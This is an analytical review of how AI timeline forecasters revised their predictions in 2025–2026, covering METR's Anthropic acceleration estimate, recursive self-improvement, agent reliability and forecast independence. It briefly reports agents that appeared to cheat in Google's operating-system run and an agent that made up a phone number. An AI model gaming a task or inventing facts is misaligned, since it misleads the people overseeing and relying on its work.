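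The gap between benchmarks and research is harder to close. The index measures performance on tasks that can be clearly specified and graded, and METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. A researcher who can run ten experiments a day still has to decide which ten are worth running. Faster gains on well-specified tasks are therefore good evidence that an AC is getting closer, but weaker evidence about a SAR, which must choose research directions as well as the best people do.

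METR's findings are even weaker evidence about TED-AI. Tadepalli argues that the AI Futures Model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as more AI research, whereas people who expect slower progress think it needs data from the outside world. METR studied only AI research at one company, so its findings should not change the mind of anyone who expects progress to stall at that step. The authors could reply that a SAR would also find ways to learn from less data, which may be true, but METR did not test this.

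### The condition and the size of the move

The group had named this kind of evidence in advance. In December 2025 Kokotajlo listed coding uplift among the things to watch, and in August Lifland and colleagues called it their favourite method for forecasting an AC. Their published model also gave a probability for an acceleration of 1.7 by November. METR's estimate exceeded the model's prediction, and the forecast moved in the direction the model implied, so this revision had a clearer test behind it than any earlier one.

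The new evidence only partly matched what they had promised to follow, which was a trend in uplift measured by repeated, high-quality studies. The evidence was a single estimate of overall progress, derived partly from a judgement about causes. They had not said how they would treat such an estimate, or how much they would discount one that rested on redacted evidence.

The size of the revision is harder to defend. Suppose, as the August model implied, that an acceleration of at least 1.7 had a 4% chance. Suppose also that a report like METR's is 60% likely if the acceleration is that high and 10% likely if it is lower (both numbers are invented). After the report, the chance would be 0.024 ÷ (0.024 + 0.096), or 20%. To raise it to 50%, the report would have to be 24 times as likely if the acceleration is at least 1.7 as if it is lower. The estimate is probably too uncertain for that, since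 the true value might be 1.3 or 3.

But the authors had good reason to doubt the 4%, because it came from a model and their own uncertainty should have been wider than the model's. If they had started from 15%, the same report would have raised the chance to 51%. How far a reader should accept the authors' revision therefore depends largely on how much the reader trusted the August model.

Kokotajlo's simple uplift formula from August offers another check. If the present uplift is 4.2 to 5.8, as Cotra's model implies, and his other inputs stay the same, an AC arrives between September and December 2027. That is five to eight months earlier than the May 2028 date the formula gave with an uplift of 2. Moving his August median for SAR forward by the same amount, from the end of 2028, puts it at about the middle of 2028. This is close to the date based on the staff's own reports and at least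 half a year later than the forecast the authors adopted. Coding uplift is probably higher than the uplift for all research labour, which would bring the date forward somewhat. Faster progress would also shorten the wait between an AC and a SAR.

The evidence therefore supports a substantial move towards earlier dates and makes 2027 a serious possibility for SAR. It does not by itself make 2027 more likely than not, unless the redacted material is as strong as METR's conclusions suggest or automation adds much more speed during the coming year. The 35–65% for TED-AI also depends on the step after SAR taking only months, which the authors already believed before METR went into Anthropic.

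## How the normal-technology authors answered the evidence of 2026

While the AI 2027 authors moved their forecasts by years, Narayanan and Kapoor kept their thesis throughout 2026. They had no dates to revise but had said what would change their minds. The table shows the status of their conditions on agents, AI research and security in early December 2026.

| Condition from 2025 | Status in December 2026 |
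|---|---|
| A general personal assistant works out of the box in 2025 or 2026 | Probably not met |
| An agent is reliable enough for shopping or wedding planning, even if slow and expensive | Not clearly met; in the authors' own App Store trial, the agent succeeded but made up a phone number |
| AI companies rapidly give AI authority over broad areas of their work | Under way in research, but people still set priorities and decide what to release |
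| The balance in cybersecurity shifts towards attackers | Unresolved; the authors accept that AI might upset it |
| AI developers achieve recursive self-improvement (RSI) | Not met, by Anthropic's and OpenAI's own accounts |
| Companies develop and deploy strong AGI by November 2035 | Not met |

### How reliable agents have become

The personal-assistant condition expires at the end of 2026, sooner than any other. The most recent evidence is indirect. In November, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capability index, among the six. A research organisation's work is harder than sending emails and booking flights, so a model could fail this test and still make a useful assistant. But the result gives little reason to think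 anyone has solved the problems Narayanan listed in 2025.

In his July 2026 talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan blamed the gap between test scores and useful work partly on reliability, which his team measures separately from accuracy. The team grouped 10 to 12 measures under four headings:

- **Consistency:** whether the agent succeeds at the same task every time.
- **Robustness:** whether it still succeeds when its environment changes slightly.
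- **Calibration:** whether it can tell, looking back, if it did the task correctly.
- **Operational safety:** whether people can recover from its mistakes, unlike the deletion of a company's live database.

An average score can mislead because it doesn't measure consistency. An agent that always succeeds at 70% of tasks and always fails at the rest gets the same average score as one with a 70% chance of success at every task. A company can safely give the first agent the tasks it always gets right, but the second has only a 17% chance of doing any given task correctly five times in a row (0.7⁵).

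Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about 24 months. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. How much that matters depends on where reliability started, since a ten-point rise removes a fifth of the failures if it started at 50% and two-thirds if it started at 85%.

Narayanan concluded that an agent can currently combine only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and doing high-stakes work. A personal assistant that handles someone's email and money needs all three. He does not treat the limit as permanent and hopes that reliability will keep improving.

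### Open-world evaluations and Google's operating system

Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are practically impossible for some very long tasks, partly because of cost. They prefer open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts a long task in the real world, usually once, and the experimenters describe in detail what it did. Their App Store and AI research experiments both work this way. The research experiment used unpublished papers, so the judges had thought about each problem for months and the agents could not look up the answer.

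AI companies run similar experiments, often to advertise their products. In May 2026, Google said that a few dozen subagents had built an operating system for $916.92. Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues objected to the very long prompt and the secret code, then asked whether the agents had written the system from scratch. Toy operating systems are common undergraduate projects, and many are available online. Google raised the possibility that the agents had copied existing code but did not report checking.

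Google also described an earlier run in which the agents appeared to cheat. It added safeguards and ran the task again, but did not say how many attempts it needed. The software around the model gave agents specialised roles and could restart them if they got stuck. Google may have tuned this software for this one task, in which case it might do worse on other complex software.

These objections mean that outsiders cannot tell how much of the achievement was due to the model, not that Google's claim was false. Google could answer most of them by publishing the prompt, the code and the logs. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues credited Google for reporting the cost and the amount of text the agents processed, and warned against dismissing all such experiments as publicity.

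In the same critique, they conceded that agents can work autonomously for long periods. This matters because Narayanan listed agents' unreliability as an obstacle in 2025. But the concession does not extend to reliability, since an agent can run for days and still produce poor work, as the two rejected papers in the research experiment showed.

### Has anyone achieved RSI?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an AI system being able to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet reached this point. In September, OpenAI also said that fully autonomous RSI was not happening, and Narayanan quoted the passage with approval.

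OpenAI did announce a more modest milestone that month. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

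So the RSI condition has not been met under the companies' definition. But the 2025 condition left RSI undefined, and Narayanan's July talk shows that whether it has been met depends heavily on the definition. At one extreme, RSI means that a model suggests many small changes to its own design, and a program tests them and keeps whatever works. Narayanan calls this glorified hyperparameter search, meaning automated tuning of a model's settings, and notes that such systems have long existed. At the other extreme, RSI means that AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI.

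If automated tuning counts, developers met the condition long before Narayanan and Kapoor set it. If AI has to replace the worldwide research community, a company could automate its entire research staff and still not meet the condition. Anthropic's definition falls between these extremes and would make a better test, but neither author has adopted it for this purpose.

### Anthropic's automation chart

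In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave outsiders a more gradual measure by proposing to track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic also published its own figures and planned to have independent evaluators check them.

For the first of these measures, Anthropic charted its research and development work by level of automation. It reported that Claude "led" 26% of the work (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), while the highest level, Level 5, was still at 0%. Narayanan found the definition of Level 5 somewhat unclear but took it to mean full autonomy on a task, which is much less than an AI building its own successor. On that reading, Claude did none of the work without people.

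Some commentators saw the chart as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. In November, the AI 2027 authors extrapolated it to a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027. Narayanan thought the chart supported neither conclusion.

### Narayanan's reply, step by step

Narayanan summarised his objection by saying that people wrongly equate the steps in a chain: delegating a task, automating a task, automating a process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. The chart measures the beginning of this chain, and each later step needs its own evidence.

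A researcher who delegates an experiment to Claude may still have to explain it, correct it and check the result, so the task is not fully automated. Narayanan expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify. People would still do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He therefore predicts that even full task automation would bring no discontinuity.

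Narayanan's main evidence comes from software engineering. In 2025, many people hoped or feared that once AI could write nearly all the code, software output would explode, customers would build their own software instead of buying it, and software engineers would become obsolete. He says that many companies and teams have since roughly reached that point, but these predictions have not come true. Teams release software moderately faster, but the benefits for users remain unclear, and concerns about code quality, maintenance and burnout are growing.

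Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, explain this with a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Engineers first decide what to build, then write and debug the code, and finally deliver a product they can maintain and take responsibility for. AI compresses the middle layer, which Narayanan estimates was about a third of the work. If AI made that third instantaneous and nothing else changed, engineers would finish the whole job 1.5 times as fast (1 ÷ ⅔). The gain would be smaller if the other two layers grow, which he thinks may be happening.

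The employment evidence is weaker than the account of the work itself. Narayanan says that every company he and Kapoor examined after layoffs blamed on AI was under financial pressure and used AI as a convenient excuse. They also used layoff notices from New York, which in March 2025 became the first state to include a checkbox about AI on such notices (Willison, 2026). Willison agrees that the data do not support claims of mass unemployment caused by AI. But layoff notices do not record jobs that companies decided not to create.

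Narayanan applies what he calls the production-progress paradox to the next step in the chain, from automating a process to faster progress. Individual scientists have become more productive, yet by most measures science as a whole has advanced more slowly. AI could make this worse because researchers who use the same few models may end up with similar ideas. Narayanan suspects it is too early to tell whether this will harm companies that rely heavily on AI for research.

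He set aside agents' current weaknesses in creativity and judgement because developers might soon overcome them. The paradox would remain even then, because people can see productivity immediately but can recognise true progress only in retrospect. For example, OpenAI measured lines of code and numbers of experiments in a November follow-up, but these show how busy researchers are. Scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index come closer to measuring progress, but only on tasks with clear answers.

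In July, Narayanan distinguished recursive self-improvement (RSI) from humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argued that none of the four implies any of the others. For example, even if an AI can improve itself in a laboratory, curing diseases still requires clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of people.

### Where the argument is vulnerable

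The claim about work between tasks is hard to refute, because if AI takes over some of that work, Narayanan could say that people had finally understood it well enough to turn it into a task. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) suggests how this could continue until none of that work is left, as companies pay people to record themselves doing it and then train the next model on the recordings. Narayanan might reply that new work will keep appearing. One could test this by measuring how many hours of human work each unit of AI progress requires. If the number falls towards zero, the human bottleneck is disappearing, whatever the remaining work is called.

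METR's November report on Anthropic challenges Narayanan's argument more directly because it estimates the speed of progress itself. If AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, delegation has already sped up progress at one company, so the first few steps in Narayanan's chain matter less. Narayanan expects a human bottleneck, but Mowshowitz stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

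The software precedent would have led to a much lower estimate. Under the simple model that Ajeya Cotra used to interpret METR's result, a labour uplift of 1.5 makes software progress about 1.2 times as fast and overall progress only 1.1 to 1.15 times as fast. METR's figure implies an uplift of 4 to 6, which would mean AI saves researchers at least three-quarters of their working time. If METR is right, either AI research contains much more "execute" work than software engineering, or AI is also compressing the other layers.

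Narayanan never applied his one-third estimate to AI research, so this counts against the precedent but is not a failed forecast. He also admitted that the precedent was no guarantee. METR could not publish much of its evidence for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so he could question that attribution. He could also argue that benchmark gains are not true progress. He made his September comments before the report came out, and neither he nor Kapoor seems to have replied to it in detail since.

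Their response to AI's results in mathematics is also limited. In July, two months after an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Narayanan said that AI was nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" in which scientists connect seemingly unrelated fields. He allowed for a few counterexamples in narrow areas such as Erdős problems. He explained that AI does best where answers are easy to verify, as with mathematical proofs.

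The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November makes "nowhere close" look too strong, at least for mathematics, even though Levent Alpöge guided Claude. Claude found a step that astonished Alpöge, and a computer's ability to verify the finished proof does not explain how. Narayanan had presented his views on creativity as hypotheses that needed testing, so this result gives him a reason to revise them without abandoning his claims about the economy.

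### Thompson's partial agreement

The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with half of the thesis in May 2026. He called the original essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing on AI he had seen. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, economic growth was average and American unemployment was below 5%. Thompson quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who said AI still could not do any 2022 job from end to end, not even translation or customer support.

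Thompson then asked what would happen if the thesis was wrong. RSI could give AI dangerous abilities faster than laws and governments could respond, and Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark had put the chance of reaching RSI by 2028 at 60%. Thompson contrasted AI with cars, which changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets. He thought risks unknown even to AI's developers might justify extraordinary regulation, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

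In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor focused on misuse. They considered an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. Controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent. They argued that since openly available models are only months behind the best ones, governments could keep dangerous capabilities scarce only through increasingly strict control over research and publishing.

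They would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. They take cybersecurity as their example. Automated tools have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years, but defenders adopted those tools too, and software became safer. For biological attacks, they suggest better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other biological materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

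Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that AI might again upset the balance between attackers and defenders, recalling that 15-year-olds had once brought down major websites. Such a shift would put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. It would be close to the cybersecurity condition Narayanan gave in 2025, but a temporary advantage for attackers would not meet that condition, and he and Kapoor still believed that defenders could recover.

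The reply's weakest part is its reliance on governments. Resilience needs many agencies and industries to work together, and Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that the American federal government is not known for doing this well. They warned that policymakers who fail to invest may be forced into the extraordinary measures the two authors oppose. Their disagreement with Thompson is therefore partly about whether governments will act in time, which has little to do with whether AI is a normal technology.

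### Did the thesis predict this evidence, or did the bar move?

| Subject | Position in 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic effects | Spread over decades because diffusion is slow | Unchanged |
| Long autonomous work | Not expected before strong AGI | Already possible for certain tasks |
| RSI | If developers achieve it, the authors are more likely to be wrong | Achievable in a laboratory, but does not imply AGI or superintelligence |
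| Policy on RSI | Build early warning systems | Closed-loop RSI is a better target for regulation than computing power |

Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably claim to have predicted the economic evidence. Their original essay, written before coding agents became widespread, separated new capabilities from their effects, and in 2025 they said that a breakthrough alone should not weaken their thesis. Software engineering is well suited to fast change because it has few regulatory barriers, yet companies still need engineers. But the AI 2027 authors expected much the same until shortly before strong AGI, so the evidence does little to show which side is right.

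theahura makes the opposite charge about AI's abilities. It was once reasonable to assume that AI could not do a given job and to ask for proof that it could, but after so many advances the burden of proof should have shifted. This criticism fits the failed expectation about long autonomous work, which Narayanan and Kapoor abandoned without saying that it counted against them. It fits their economic argument less well, since that argument never depended on a fixed list of things AI cannot do.

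The RSI condition has become the one with the least clear threshold. In 2025, the authors treated RSI as a reason to think they were wrong. In July 2026, Narayanan argued that even if a company achieved it within a year, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. These positions are compatible, because RSI could make the thesis less likely without refuting it, and the authors had already said in 2025 that diffusion might stay slow even if AI methods improved explosively. But Narayanan has now explained why the thesis might survive RSI, and neither author has said what kind of RSI would seriously weaken it.

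Narayanan's policy view changed more clearly. He wrote in September that people must keep enough points of contact with the research process to remain in control, and that fully closed-loop recursive self-improvement (RSI) could break this balance. He considers closed-loop RSI a more important and practical target for regulation than thresholds based on computing power, superintelligence or harm. Such a rule would be precautionary, one of the marks of an extraordinary intervention that he and Kapoor had criticised in May. But it would apply to the companies running the loop, and legislators could pass it in the normal way.

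A ban would also make his forecast harder to test. If regulators required people to stay involved, the human bottleneck would persist even if AI research could do without them.

Until then, Anthropic's chart offers a clearer test than the RSI condition. Narayanan expects by default that nothing will change abruptly as the line for Level 4, one step below full autonomy, approaches 100%. If Anthropic keeps publishing the chart and independent evaluators keep measuring its rate of progress, a sharp acceleration at that point would count against that expectation. He has not said how sharp the acceleration would have to be.

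## How other forecasters revised over the same period

A rebuilt model explains much of why the AI 2027 authors pushed their dates back in 2025. Among forecasters who did not use that model, most who published revisions also pushed their dates back in 2025 or moved them up in 2026, by one to three years. The 2025 revisions suggest that something else was also pushing dates back, though several of these forecasters had worked with the AI 2027 authors or relied on the same data.

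### Later dates in 2025

Nikola Jurkovic, who wrote the original timelines forecast with Lifland, lengthened his timeline in July 2025. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) quotes him as changing his median from about three years away to about four, for AI that can automate more than 95% of the remote jobs of 2022. That moves the median from about mid-2028 to mid-2029. He attributed much of the change to a result that he ranked among the most important so far for his timelines. FutureSearch does not name the result, but it could plausibly be METR's developer trial, which came out that month and found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

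FutureSearch, a forecasting company that also contributed to the original forecast, had predicted a superhuman coder in 2032. This was partly because the scenario needs at least one leading company to devote most of its resources to AI for internal use, and FutureSearch doubted that many would. In October 2025, it found that Anthropic was using coding agents heavily to speed up its own research, while OpenAI had turned towards consumer products such as its Sora video app, and Google DeepMind had not changed course. FutureSearch called this light evidence for its slower forecast and kept the 2032 date.

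FutureSearch was one of the few forecasters to name this evidence in advance, but its test had a weakness, because a single company is enough to bring about the scenario. FutureSearch answered that Anthropic was also the company most likely to slow down for safety reasons, which made an AI 2027-style takeoff there less likely. A year later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

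After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt roughly halved his estimate of the probability that AI research would be fully automated within three years. He extended METR's trend with a doubling time of 170 days and projected that AI would succeed at 80% of month-long tasks in about four years. He thought automation might start to speed up AI research substantially at that point.

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, a much larger group, changed their forecasts in a similar way. In February 2026 they gave a 50% chance of general AI by 2033, two years later than they had estimated a year earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

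### What Anthropic's prediction required

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for weeks. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025, Greenblatt gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. He proposed counting it as clearly false if AI obviously could not automate all or almost all AI research by the start of July 2027.

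To allow an earlier check, he worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. He got this schedule by compressing the sequence of events in AI 2027 to 60% of its length.

| Date | Speedup of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 | One day's work |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Two weeks' work |
| September 2026 | About 5 | Many months' work |
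| December 2026 | AI does almost all the engineering itself | Almost everything |
| February 2027 | AI does almost all AI research itself | Almost everything |

Greenblatt himself expected much less by early 2027: a speedup of about 2, and success at most tasks that take one working day.

The speedups stayed surprisingly close to the schedule. In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made research engineering at Anthropic 1.75 times as productive, very close to the schedule's figure for March. In November, Cotra's simple model, applied to METR's findings, gave an uplift of 4 to 6 for research labour, a range that includes the schedule's figure for September.

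The task lengths fell behind schedule in the second half of the year. Greenblatt suggested halving METR's 50% time horizon to estimate the length of real tasks inside a company. An outside estimate gave Mythos Preview a horizon of about 87 hours, and halving that gives roughly 43 hours, or one working week. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach two weeks in late July, only a month or two late. But it would not reach three months of work, about 500 hours, until mid-2027, and the schedule called for even longer tasks by September 2026.

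Anthropic's prediction therefore looks likely to fail. In October, METR found that AI at the company still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important research on its own. But if these estimates are roughly right, AI exceeded Greenblatt's expectations for early 2027 well ahead of time. The schedule he had considered very unlikely matched the speedups in 2026 better than his own forecast did.

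### Earlier dates in 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she added some time because growth might have sped up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), published the following month, she already considered her software forecasts much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had by then reached about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader. Her revision is unusually easy to check because METR measured the same quantity she had forecast.

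Greenblatt's next revision was larger than the trend alone would justify. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's April update, a reader pointed out to a forecaster, evidently Greenblatt, that the latest trend put success at month-long tasks in February 2029. That was only about six months earlier than his estimate after GPT-5, yet he had brought his median for full automation forward by two years. He replied that he now expected faster progress, more help from AI along the way, and an earlier start to superexponential growth in time horizons. The measured trend therefore directly accounts for about a quarter of the shift, and the rest came from his judgement of what would happen beyond the data.

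FutureSearch revised its forecast the least. Its April *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved the expected arrival of the superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031, mainly because events had started to resemble the scenario. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, a skill that emerged from general improvements in coding, much as AI 2027 had described. Anthropic then limited access to about 40 organisations. The company had also clashed with the Pentagon over its limits on military use. The Defense Secretary designated it a supply chain risk, but a federal judge blocked the designation.

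The hacking results are relevant to how soon AI will automate coding, but the political parallels are hardly relevant because a government could punish an AI company whether superhuman coders were two years away or ten. FutureSearch still thought the research bottlenecks and commercial distractions behind its original forecast were real, but now doubted they would slow development very much. It did not derive the one-year shift from a model.

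Sentinel, a team that tries to anticipate large-scale risks, made the largest change. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, amid concern that AI was speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. The article appeared on 19 November, two weeks after METR's report on Anthropic and nine days after the AI 2027 authors' revision.

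### Why the dates do not fit on one scale

These forecasts concern different events. The table compares the requirements of five questions and the most recent dates given for them.

| Question | Requirements | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch: superhuman coder | AI does any coding task that the best company engineer does, much faster and more cheaply | 2031 |
| Jurkovic: remote work | AI can automate over 95% of the remote jobs of 2022 | Mid-2029 |
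| Metaculus: general AI | One system passes tests of conversation, knowledge and programming, and can assemble a model car | 2033 |
| LEAP panel: AGI | AI beats experts in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the human cost | 2050 |
| 2023 survey of AI researchers: high-level machine intelligence | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |

80,000 Hours points out that the Metaculus question is both too strict and too lenient as a measure of useful AI. Its model-car condition depends on robotics, so the question could stay open for years after AI can do most office work. But none of its conditions tests whether AI can carry out a long project or have an original scientific idea. The community's date could move because of changed expectations about robotics rather than anything that matters for automating AI research.

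The Metaculus community gives very different dates for different definitions. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) lists the community's forecast for "weakly general AI" as February 2028, more than five years before its date for general AI. Wording had an even larger effect in the 2023 survey. The researchers' 50% date was 2116 when the organisers asked about occupations, compared with 2047 when they asked about tasks, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

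LEAP is a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, contrasts LEAP's detailed definition with the prediction "AGI 2027" in the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich. The report grades its predictions every year and counts one as correct only if every part comes true, but it doesn't define AGI, so it will have no standard for grading this one. It judged two of its ten previous predictions correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

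Differing definitions explain only some of the gaps between forecasters. Automating 95% of remote jobs is harder than automating coding, yet Jurkovic expects it about two years before FutureSearch expects a superhuman coder, so they must also disagree about the speed of progress. Comparing how far each forecaster moved on an unchanged question is safer than comparing their dates.

### How forecasters did on short-range questions

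Short-range questions can show whether forecasters expected too much or too little. The AI Digest's AI 2025 survey asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI published the results, which include the following.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
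| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Forecasters were close on most benchmarks but underestimated revenue by a factor of nearly two. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the companies were earning about $6.4 billion. But many participants also expected revenue to double or triple, when it grew about 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure, their forecasts would have reached at most $19.2 billion.

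The participants underestimated revenue even though they were unusually optimistic about how fast AI would advance. Half of them expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. That half was no more accurate overall than those who expected such machines later, so accuracy on one-year questions did not show whose long-range view was better.

These results make disappointing progress a less convincing explanation for why forecasts moved later during 2025. Benchmark scores rose about as fast as a group of optimists had expected, and revenue rose much faster. AI progress did fall behind the AI 2027 scenario, but that scenario was faster than most of its authors' median forecasts.

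In 2026, forecasters more clearly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In a LEAP survey conducted from 20 April to 11 May, experts, superforecasters and the public all expected the 80% time horizon to reach between three and four hours by the end of the year (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says AI had already reached three hours in April.

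The panel's longer-term forecasts also look slow. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. If the horizon doubled every four months from three hours in April 2026, it would reach eight hours around October 2026. The superforecasters expected AGI in 2047 and the experts three years later, so both groups evidently thought much work would remain after AI could handle a day's work.

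Todd, who sits on the panel, also graded his own forecasts. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. In early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium problems.

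Todd thought he might have been too optimistic only about his revenue forecast. His median for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026, and in October he still thought the outcome was within his confidence interval. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment. The underestimates therefore concern what AI can do and how much customers pay for it, and they do not contradict the normal-technology authors' economic forecast.

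### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a public record for longer than any of the other forecasters here. On 1 January 2018, he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. For each development, he predicted that it would happen by a given year, would not happen before a given year, or would not happen before 2050. He never edits the original wording. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judged that the predictions had held up pretty well but were slightly too optimistic overall, even though many readers had thought them very pessimistic in 2018.

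Brooks argues that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people often confuse them. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same distinction. Brooks's record is some evidence for it, because he made dated predictions years before ChatGPT. He predicted that AI's next big thing would arrive no earlier than 2023. Large language models fit that date, though he admits that he didn't know what the big thing would be and was lucky with the year.

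Brooks grades his own forecasts. One of his categories, "hemming and hawing", covers cases where something seems to have happened but people are still quietly doing part of the work. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, for example, Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic lights and sent requests for remote staff to confirm what they should do. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections. The category is reasonable in a case like this, but it is open to dispute because Brooks decides how much human help is too much.

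His newer predictions, for the decade to 2036, are less precise. He expects the dexterity of humanoid robots to remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands, a prediction that will be fairly easy to judge. He also expects companies to build mechanisms around language models to box them in, as they already do to some extent. None of the five predictions is about when AI might automate AI research. Brooks's predictions about robots and taxis could all come true even if the AI 2027 authors were right about 2027, so his scorecard is a poor test of their revisions.

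### How independent are the revisions?

The forecasters who moved together had also been reading one another's work. Jurkovic and FutureSearch both worked on the original AI 2027 timelines forecast. Greenblatt based his schedule for Anthropic's prediction on the AI 2027 scenario, and he thanked Kokotajlo, Lifland and Cotra for comments or discussion. The AI Futures Project records that Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 in August 2025, after a conversation with Greenblatt. According to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo drew on METR's developer study and a private estimate from Greenblatt a year later when he chose a value for present uplift. Lifland has been a leader of Samotsvety, a forecasting team that also includes Sentinel's head.

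In October 2025, FutureSearch treated the fact that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic had moved their medians later as slight evidence that its own forecast had differed from theirs in the right direction. It conceded that a takeoff in 2029 or 2032 would still make their forecasts closer to the truth than its own. The three revisions may not have been independent evidence, because METR's trial had influenced Lifland and may have influenced Jurkovic. FutureSearch could therefore have counted a single study of 16 developers more than once.

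Such overlap reduces the value of averaging forecasts. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is worth as much as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasts. For six forecasters with a correlation of 0.6 (an invented figure), this is 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5. Adding more forecasters hardly helps, since a thousand with the same correlation are worth fewer than 1.7 independent ones.

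Forecasts moved together in early 2026 in large part because they drew on METR's time-horizon data. The AI 2027 authors had adopted the faster trend from METR's new task suite, and the reader who questioned Greenblatt used a similar doubling time of 125 days. If the new suite overstated the trend, all of these forecasts would be too early.

Forecasters can reasonably rely on the same good data and still interpret it differently. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same evidence in August 2026, but their forecasts were 26 months apart. The revenue figures, which come from customers' payments and are independent of METR's tasks, also grew faster than most forecasters expected. The move towards earlier dates in spring 2026 was therefore based on at least two separate kinds of evidence.

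The November revisions are based on narrower evidence. The AI 2027 authors relied most on METR's assessment of Anthropic, and the timing suggests that this assessment also influenced Sentinel. If METR has overestimated how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, both groups' dates are probably too early.
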